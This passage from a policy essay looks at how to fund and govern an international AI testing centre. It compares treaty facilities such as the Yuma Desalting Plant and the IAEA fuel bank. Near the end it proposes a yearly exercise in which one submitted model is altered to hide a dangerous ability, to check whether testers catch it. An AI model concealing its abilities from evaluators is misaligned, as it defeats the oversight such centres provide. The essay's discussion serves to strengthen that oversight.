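| UN assessments (22 to 20.004) | $524 million | $476 million |
| AI clusters, May 2025 (75 to 15) | $833 million | $167 million |
| AI compute since 2022 (72 to 10) | $878 million | $122 million |

The first two rules differ by only $24 million, a small sum for the world's two largest economies. But the UN scale changes every three years. The United Nations charges permanent members of the Security Council extra for peacekeeping, and China's peacekeeping rate rose from 18.7 percent in 2024 to 23.8 percent in 2025, while the American rate fell slightly. Under the 2024 rates, the United States would have paid $591 million and China $409 million. The 2025 rates give the same split as in the table, because the surcharge raises both countries' rates by the same proportion.

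The two computing estimates measure different things, and smuggling makes them less reliable. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If the customs estimate missed all of these, China's figure would rise by half, and admitting to chips that arrived in breach of American law would raise its bill from $122 million to about $172 million. Outside researchers could not easily correct a false declaration, since the site-by-site database described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only 44 percent of the world's AI compute.

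A computing key would also do little to slow the leader down, because the United States would already pay most of the cost and adding chips would hardly change its share. With shares of 75 and 15, a 10 percent expansion of American capacity would raise the American bill from $833 million to $846 million, or 1.5 percent. The same expansion in China would raise the Chinese bill by 8 percent.

### Paying and voting

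Governments that pay more usually expect more influence. If votes followed money, the computing key would give the United States at least 83 percent of them, and China would have little reason to join a centre that could judge its models over its objections. If the two countries had equal votes instead, Congress might ask why Americans were paying five times as much for half the control. Equal shares avoid both problems. China would pay far more than its share of the chips would suggest, but it might accept that in return for equal status.

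In a two-country centre, weighting votes by UN assessments would be no better for China than weighting them by computing, because the other country would still hold a majority, with 52 percent. The two governments would need a rule requiring both to agree on decisions.

More members would not remove the need for such a rule. Suppose Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and France also joined, and all six countries paid by their UN rates:

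| Country | Payment | Share of votes if votes follow money |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $352 million | 35.2% |
| China | $320 million | 32.0% |
| Japan | $111 million | 11.1% |
| Germany | $91 million | 9.1% |
| United Kingdom | $64 million | 6.4% |
| France | $62 million | 6.2% |

If decisions needed two thirds of the votes, the United States and its four allies could outvote China with 68 percent, but China and those four countries could not outvote the United States with 64.8 percent. A small difference in payment would therefore give the United States, but not China, a veto. One solution, based on the Multilateral Fund's double majority, is to require the consent of both leading powers and of most other members.

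The UN scale has a clear advantage when poorer countries join. Its minimum rate is 0.001 percent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent. If every UN member took part in the $1 billion centre, the smallest bills would be $10,000 and no least developed country would pay more than $100,000. Equal shares among 193 members would cost each of them about $5.2 million.

### A levy on chips or developers

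Under the polluter-pays principle, the companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity should pay, so taxpayers do not have to cover the whole cost. Companies owned 80 percent of that capacity in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019, according to Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

A levy on chips would be fairly easy to collect because so few companies supply them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of total compute. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so a 1 percent levy would raise about $310 per chip, and sales of 3.2 million chips would cover the $1 billion. The levy would also cover chips that are smuggled to China, because the maker would pay it before the chips leave the factory.

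American companies buy most of these chips, so they would bear most of the cost. Congress would have to approve the levy, and its members might object to taxing American firms for a centre that China half controls. China would need to charge its own chipmakers, such as Huawei, at the same rate.

The chip levy is a better place to start than a levy on large training runs, which would not cover the computation used to run finished models and would depend on the training records that are hardest to verify. A training levy would be more precise, though, because large runs create most of the work for testers. It should apply only to the FLOP above a threshold, so that a developer just over the line pays almost nothing extra and has little reason to hide the excess.

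Unlike government contributions, both levies raise less money when AI development slows, which may be what the agreement is trying to achieve. If a limit on computing halved chip sales, a fixed levy of 1 percent would bring in $500 million instead of $1 billion, while inspectors might have as much work as before. The governments should therefore set the budget first and adjust the rate each year to meet it, much as EMEP calculates its contributions.

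### Should companies pay for the centre that judges them?

Companies can reasonably pay for safety testing, but they should not choose the testers or negotiate the fee. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported false readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

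AI companies face a similar temptation. Nicolas Miailhe writes in The Korea Times that nine of the twelve leading companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution but move them as competition grows. An evaluator who depends on those companies for future contracts would find it hard to object to such changes.

Companies can still have some influence under central payment. The US Food and Drug Administration has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992, and they generally owe the fee whether or not it approves the drug. But the agency negotiates the fees and its review deadlines with the industry every five years, and critics say the deadlines put pressure on reviewers. Norland and Sudland could collect the levy themselves, give the centre a fixed multi-year budget and assign evaluators to models at random. A company that disliked a result could then appeal, but it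 could not pay a different evaluator instead.

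## Why do facilities built under treaties sit unused, and can an agreement prevent it?

Facilities built under treaties tend to sit unused when whoever controls the material they treat finds a cheaper place to send it. The Yuma Desalting Plant in Arizona, built to help the United States meet its salinity agreement with Mexico, cost about $250 million and ran for 586 days in its first 28 years. An agreement can prevent some of this waste by requiring the use of a facility and setting dates to reconsider it. But some facilities are meant to stand idle until an emergency, so negotiators also have to work out whether an unused facility is being wasted or held in reserve.

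### How the Yuma plant came to stand idle

The United States built the Yuma Desalting Plant alone. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Yuma Desalting Plant History*, it planned the plant as a permanent way to meet the salinity limit in Minute 242. Mexico had little reason to care whether the salty drainage from the Wellton-Mohawk farms was treated at a plant or bypassed the river in a drain, as long as the water it received met the limit.

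The American states on the river cared a great deal, because drainage sent around the river no longer counted towards Mexico's share and had to be replaced with fresh water from their reservoirs. The plant's real purpose was therefore to save water. *A Very Short History of Yuma Desalting Plant* (Bailey, 2021) quotes a 1973 federal study that called treating the drainage "the only method acceptable to United States interests". Under *43 U.S.C. § 1571 Water Quality Improvement*, the Secretary of the Interior "is authorized to" build, operate and maintain the plant, but Congress did not require anyone to run it.

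The plant uses reverse osmosis, pumping water through membranes that hold back the salt. Operators blend the clean water with some untreated drainage and release the mixture into the Colorado, while the brine is discharged into the drain. At full capacity the plant can produce 73 million gallons (about 276,000 cubic metres) a day. Engineers had planned for around 100 million gallons, but better irrigation and the retirement of some farmland reduced the drainage before construction began. According to a table kept by the Colorado Department of Natural Resources, the estimated cost rose from $62.1 million in 1973 prices to $264.5 million in 1992 prices. General inflation explains most of that increase.

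Operators started the plant at one-third capacity on 31 July 1992 and ran it until 15 January 1993, when floods on the Gila River damaged the canal that supplied it. The contractor expected repairs by April 1994, but the Bureau of Reclamation had no money to run the plant afterwards and little need to, because the wet years had diluted the salt in the Colorado. It put the plant into "ready reserve", which meant it should be able to start within a year of receiving funds.

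The plant has run twice since then:

- **2007:** It ran for three months at about a tenth of capacity, mainly to show that it still worked. This cost $2.07 million.
- **2010–11:** It ran for 328 days at one-third capacity without a single stoppage. Water agencies serving central Arizona, southern California and southern Nevada shared the cost with the federal government, in return for credits to use the water it saved.

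The three runs add up to 5.7 percent of the days between July 1992 and July 2020. (Bailey gives 4.2 percent, but calculates it over 38 years instead of 28.) The plant has never run above one-third capacity.

### The temporary drain that became permanent

As an interim measure until the plant was ready, the United States had to send all the drainage down the concrete bypass drain, which carries it into Mexico by gravity. This arrangement has now lasted more than 50 years. Keeping that salt out of the river allowed it to meet the limit without the plant. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Yuma Desalting Plant Demonstration Run Report* (2008) gives this and favourable river flows as the reasons for leaving the plant in reserve.

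The drain costs little to run, but it uses up water. At full capacity the plant could save about 90,000 acre-feet a year, according to KTAR, an Arizona radio station. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Yuma Desalting Plant Readiness Assessment Update* (2004) put the price of the plant's water at $307 to $482 per acre-foot. *Evaluation of Potential Impacts of Operating the Yuma Desalting Plant* (Cullom and Morfin, 2020) reports that central Arizona's water district was paying $247.20 per acre-foot for conservation. At that price, replacing 90,000 acre-feet would cost about $22 million a year, while producing it at Yuma would cost $28 million to $43 million, even at 2004 prices.

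The two costs also fall on different budgets. The Bureau of Reclamation would have to ask Congress for money to run the plant, but it pays nothing for the water lost through the drain. In wet years the loss hardly mattered to anyone. When drought made it matter to the cities, their water agencies offered to help pay for the 2010–11 run. Including preparing the plant and returning it to reserve, that run cost $15.97 million and saved 30,496 acre-feet, or about $524 per acre-foot.

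Meanwhile, the drainage had unexpectedly revived a wetland, the Ciénega de Santa Clara, which had been completely dry in 1950. According to El Economista's *Desalación y naturaleza* (2026), the two governments ended the drain on a dry plain about 20 kilometres from the sea, and water began to flow there in 1976. The wetland now supports more than 300,000 migratory waterbirds. Running the plant at full capacity would take most of the wetland's water and replace it with a smaller flow of brine, and El Economista expects that the wetland would disappear. Mexico protects the land as a reserve, but no rule guarantees the wetland's water supply.

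Before the 2010–11 run, the United States, Mexico and environmental organisations agreed to supply the wetland with 30,000 acre-feet of other water. This protected the wetland for a year but used about as much water as the plant saved. If a permanent restart needed the same arrangement at three times the scale, there would be little reason to run the plant.

### The price of staying ready

The Yuma Desalting Plant's "ready reserve" status gradually came to mean that the plant was far from ready. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Yuma Desalting Plant Readiness Assessment* (2002) reviewed earlier promises and found that restarting the plant would take years.

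| Date of estimate | Time needed to restart | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 3 months, if the membranes were usable | – |
| 1996 | 1 year after funding | – |
| 2002 | 2 to 4 years | $26.1 million |
| 2004 | 2 to 4 years | $26.9 million |
| 2017 | – | $30 million to $50 million |

The 2017 figure comes from Public News Service (2017). KTAR cites an estimate of more than $55 million for full capacity.

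The plant had stopped while engineers were still finding faults in the design. By 2002 they had listed 17, which would cost $14.8 million to fix, but repairs had stopped around 1996 because managers doubted it made sense to repair a plant nobody planned to use. According to the assessment, staff also came to believe it would never run. In the 2001 financial year, only $1.5 million of the $7.8 million spent on Yuma's salinity works went towards keeping the plant ready. Research received almost twice as much and found ways to save more than $1.3 million a year in operating costs, though these savings were of limited value while the plant was idle.

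After the critical assessment, spending on readiness doubled within two years and the maintenance backlog fell by almost half. The 2007 run confirmed that old equipment could still work. But the 2010–11 run produced a list of parts to replace before any long period of operation, including pumps, valves and 11,000 feet of corroding pipe. Full capacity would also require about 10,000 new membranes.

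By 2020, keeping the plant on standby cost about $8 million a year. That February, a Bureau of Reclamation planning team compared the options and ranked selling the plant highest. It also put forward operating the plant, demolishing it and finding a private partner. The team ranked keeping the plant on standby last and rejected that option.

The Bureau of Reclamation is nevertheless preparing to keep the Yuma Desalting Plant in reserve. In April 2026 it issued a notice, *Operation and Maintenance Services for Yuma Desalting Plant* (2026), asking companies whether they could maintain the plant for another five years. The Bureau foresees no immediate need for full operation, but the notice allows for short trial runs at one-third, two-thirds or full capacity. The inquiry was meant to help plan a contract and did not yet invite bids.

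Some politicians want the plant restored. The Office of Congressman Biggs, an Arizona Republican, named it in an April 2026 appeal for federal drought money, and the Bureau later announced $450 million for the Colorado basin. In September, Biggs introduced a bill that would authorise $19 billion for new water supplies and restore the plant (Turisk, 2026, *Rep. Andy Biggs introduces bill to keep Colorado River Basin from shrinking*). Even if the bill passed, Congress would normally have to provide the money separately, because an authorisation only permits spending. The bill would also leave the wetland's claim to the water unresolved.

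### Krasnoyarsk, the fuel bank and South Bay

Yuma is imperfect evidence about joint facilities because one country built it and could decide for itself whether to use it. In three other cases, one government or group of donors paid for a facility that depended on somebody else.

In the 1990s the United States agreed to build a plant near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, to dispose of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel from missiles that Russia was scrapping under arms-control treaties. In early 2002, after the United States had spent about $95 million, Russian officials disclosed that Russia had used the heptyl to launch commercial satellites. This disposed of the fuel, as the project intended, but left the plant with nothing to process, and the United States eventually took it apart. The Pentagon's inspector general found that no agreement had obliged Russia to deliver the fuel.

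Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to load one large reactor. A member state that meets its safeguards obligations can buy from the reserve if politics or another exceptional event cuts off its normal supply. Donors gave $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for about 20 years. No state is known to have drawn on it, but that doesn't mean it has failed. The reserve is meant to reassure countries that they can rely on imported fuel instead of building enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

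The South Bay plant in San Diego has been overloaded rather than unused. The United States and Mexico agreed in 1990 to build it to treat sewage from Tijuana. It was designed for 25 million gallons a day, but Tijuana grew, the city's own pumps and pipes failed, and more sewage arrived than the plant could handle. Neglected maintenance made the problem worse, and pollution has closed nearby beaches for years at a time. In 2025 the commission that runs the plant raised its capacity to 35 million gallons a day, with a plan to reach 50 million.

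### Why one plant is idle and another overloaded

| Facility | Who controls what reaches it | What happened to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Yuma | The US government | It fell in wet years, and the drain removed the salt anyway |
| Krasnoyarsk | The Russian government | It vanished when the fuel found a paying use |
| IAEA fuel bank | States that lose their supplier | Rare from the start |
| South Bay | Nobody, since sewage runs downhill | It grew with the city |

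Control over the input explains most of the difference. When someone has to choose to supply a facility, they may choose a cheaper alternative instead. American officials could send the drainage elsewhere and Russian officials could sell the fuel, but sewage reached San Diego without anyone in Tijuana having to decide to send it.

Large works take so long to build that conditions can change before they open. Nineteen years passed between Minute 242 and the Yuma plant's first water. In that time, farmers reduced their drainage, and the programme to keep salt out of the river further upstream began to work. Both changes made the plant less necessary, so its disuse is partly a sign that the wider effort succeeded.

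The lack of an operating budget at Yuma was mostly a symptom of disuse rather than a cause. Once the cities wanted the water, they found part of the money within a year. South Bay was also short of maintenance money, yet it was overloaded. A secure budget would have kept Yuma in better repair but would not have given anyone a reason to run it.

The lack of a duty to use the facility was decisive at Krasnoyarsk, but such a duty might have done harm at Yuma. The Bureau of Reclamation estimated in 2004 that full operation would cost $23.6 million to $28.8 million a year, and in the wet years of the 1990s that money would have been spent cleaning water that already met the limit.

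The wetland came to depend on the plant staying idle only after the other causes had appeared. It did not stop the plant in 1993, but it has made every proposal to restart it harder. Public opinion also protects the plant from closure. When the Bureau of Reclamation consulted people in 1994, they reacted strongly against shutting it down. The river states had accepted Minute 242 partly because the plant was meant to return their water, which may be why keeping it idle has been easier to defend than openly closing it. Because people opposed both running and closing the plant, standby was the only option that required no new decision.

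### Waste or insurance?

An idle facility is worth keeping if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of keeping it. For each year, the condition is:

p × q × (L − R) > S

Here p is the chance of an emergency, q is the chance that the facility can start in time, L is the loss it would prevent, R is the extra cost of running it, and S is the yearly cost of keeping it on standby.

Cullom and Morfin estimate L for Yuma. In August 2019, Lake Mead, the largest reservoir on the river, was forecast to be at 1,089.4 feet, just under the 1,090 feet that triggers a cut in deliveries. Central Arizona lost 192,000 acre-feet for 2020. Cullom and Morfin calculate that running the plant at full capacity through 2019 would have raised the forecast to 1,090.2 feet and avoided the cut, which they value at $47.5 million. This is close to the best case for the plant, because they worked for the district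 that lost the water and chose a year in which less than a foot of water determined whether there was a cut.

If a year of full operation costs $28.8 million, the net gain is $47.5 million − $28.8 million = $18.7 million. Standby costs $8 million a year, so even if the plant could always start in time, such an emergency would have to occur in at least 8 ÷ 18.7 = 43 percent of years for standby to break even. Including the $26.9 million restart cost makes the net gain negative if the plant runs for only one year, although a longer run could spread that cost.

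In reality, q would have been close to zero, because the forecast that triggered the cut came about four months before the cut began and the plant needed at least two years to start. Standby might still have some value as protection against a much longer drought or a dispute with Mexico over the drain, but nobody has estimated that value. On the available figures, keeping Yuma on standby looks more like waste than insurance.

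The result for the fuel bank is very different. Spread over 20 years, $150 million is $7.5 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so at $50 per megawatt-hour, a year without fuel costs about $394 million. The buyer pays the market price for the uranium, as it would have anyway, so R is small. The uranium is already in storage, so q should be high. The bank then pays for itself if it prevents one such year about every 53 years (7.5 ÷ 394 = 1.9 percent). This calculation excludes any benefit from the bank's main purpose, which is to discourage new enrichment plants.

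### A testing centre with no models to test

An AI testing centre would depend on other people's decisions, as Krasnoyarsk did, because developers own the models. A developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to stay away. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute that access. Later in 2024, the British and American institutes did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A testing centre can therefore get models through voluntary cooperation, but the companies decide when to provide them.

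Testers need more than basic access to a model. They may need versions without the usual safeguards, enough computing power to run long tasks, and several weeks before the release date. If a company supplies only the public version two days before launch, the centre will appear to be in use, but its staff will learn little.

The tests can also go out of date, as METR's early tasks did, even if the building and staff remain. A centre that opened with excellent tests but no budget for new ones could be measuring very little within a year or two.

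The same calculation can be used to estimate the cost of these failures. As before, Norland and Sudland's centre costs $90 million a year plus $1 million per model. Assume that developers build ten large models a year, with a 2 percent yearly chance that one of them would cause a $20 billion disaster. Good tests catch a dangerous model 60 percent of the time, and outdated tests 20 percent. Without a duty to submit, developers send three of the ten models to the centre.

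| Arrangement | Expected loss avoided per year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| All models submitted, good tests | $240 million | $100 million |
| Three in ten submitted, good tests | $72 million | $93 million |
| All submitted, outdated tests | $80 million | $100 million |
| Three in ten submitted, outdated tests | $24 million | $93 million |

The top row is 2 percent × 60 percent × $20 billion = $240 million. In the rows below it, the centre costs more than it is worth, and the only differences are in what it receives or how current its tests are. When every model arrives, replacing outdated tests with good ones adds $160 million of protection, so the two governments could spend heavily on new tests before the expense outweighed the benefit. The exact results depend on the invented probabilities. The figures for voluntary submission are also generous, because they assume that a dangerous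 model is as likely to arrive as a safe one. All four rows assume that somebody can stop the release after a bad result.

A strict limit on training could also leave the centre with little to do. If Norland and Sudland banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and everyone obeyed, few new models would need testing, much as the upstream salt programme reduced the need for the Yuma plant. The centre would still be useful in case someone cheated or the ban collapsed. Its staff could keep in practice by testing models already in use and preparing harder tests. They should not move entirely into research, as happened at Yuma, because they might then lose the ability to examine a new model at short notice.

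### What an agreement can do about it

An agreement could require facilities to be built in stages. In 2004 the largest operating reverse-osmosis plant had 29 percent of the Yuma plant's capacity, so Yuma's designers had scaled up technology that nobody had proved at that size. Building a third of the plant first would have revealed the faults and weak demand more cheaply, though it would have saved less than two-thirds of the money because running at one-third capacity took about two-thirds of the equipment. AI testing is easier to expand in stages because the partners could start with rented computing power and a small staff, then add more when the number of models justified it.

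An agreement should protect a facility's operating money and tie it to readiness. A multi-year fund would let a testing centre keep specialists who could otherwise leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies. The fund also needs a purpose that outsiders can check, as the Yuma accounts for 2001 show. Norland and Sudland could require the centre to demonstrate each year that it can begin testing an unfamiliar model within, say, two weeks.

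An agreement should require parties to supply what a facility needs, rather than require the facility to run. A rule that the Yuma desalting plant must run every year would have wasted money and dried out the wetland. A rule that Russia must deliver its heptyl rocket fuel, or repay part of the cost of the disposal plant if it sold the fuel, would have cost little and given the United States a warning before it finished the plant. For AI, the equivalent rule would require developers to submit every model trained above a set number of FLOP, give testers the access they need, and wait for the testers' report before releasing the model. The testers should have a deadline, or developers will fairly complain that slow testing amounts to a second ban.

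**Set the trigger early enough.** A standby facility with a long start-up time needs a trigger well below the danger level. If the measured quantity doubles every h months and preparation takes d months, preparation should begin at:

danger level ÷ 2^(d/h)

In an earlier example, Norland and Sudland forbade the release of models that could complete tasks longer than 40 hours. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months and the centre needs eight months to prepare, it should start preparing when models can complete 10-hour tasks (40 ÷ 2^2 = 10). The forecast could be wrong and the centre could still be late, so the governments should begin earlier if preparation is cheap.

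An agreement could require regular exercises. The Yuma trials were worth their cost because they replaced guesses with measurements. The 2010–11 run cost $7 million less than planned and still showed that some equipment would not last. But trials at a tenth or a third of capacity leave doubts about full operation. A testing centre could hold a yearly exercise in which several models arrive in the same week, one of them altered to hide a dangerous ability. If the staff missed the altered model, the governments would know to improve their tests before a real case arrived.

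**Temporary arrangements should have an end date.** While Norland and Sudland were building their centre, companies would presumably test their own models. They would plan releases around that system, and outside firms would sell services to support it. By the time the centre opened, many people would prefer the system it was meant to replace. An expiry date would force a decision while those interests were still small. Where an interim arrangement has created something valuable, as the drain did, the agreement should also give the people who depend on it a hearing and, if necessary, a replacement.

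**Keeping a facility on standby should require a vote.** At Yuma, standby continued after the Bureau of Reclamation's own planners had ranked it last. An agreement could instead close a facility after five years unless the partners, given estimates of p, q, L, R and S, voted to renew it. Renewal should be easy for a facility like the fuel bank. But a partner could let a facility close out of spite during an unrelated quarrel, so any facility that guards against catastrophe should get at least a year's notice and an independent review before it closes.

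**Partners should agree on refunds before anyone pays.** The long argument between the Netherlands and France over unused salt storage arose because a contract did not say clearly how to treat fixed costs. A simple rule is to spread the building cost evenly over the facility's expected life and refund the share for the remaining years. If Norland paid $180 million towards a centre in Sudland with a ten-year life, and Sudland stopped submitting models after four years, Norland would get back six-tenths, or $108 million. If demand disappeared through nobody's fault, the partners should share the loss by the same percentages as the original cost. Otherwise the host would have a reason to keep the centre open, and even to invent work for it, to avoid paying the refund.
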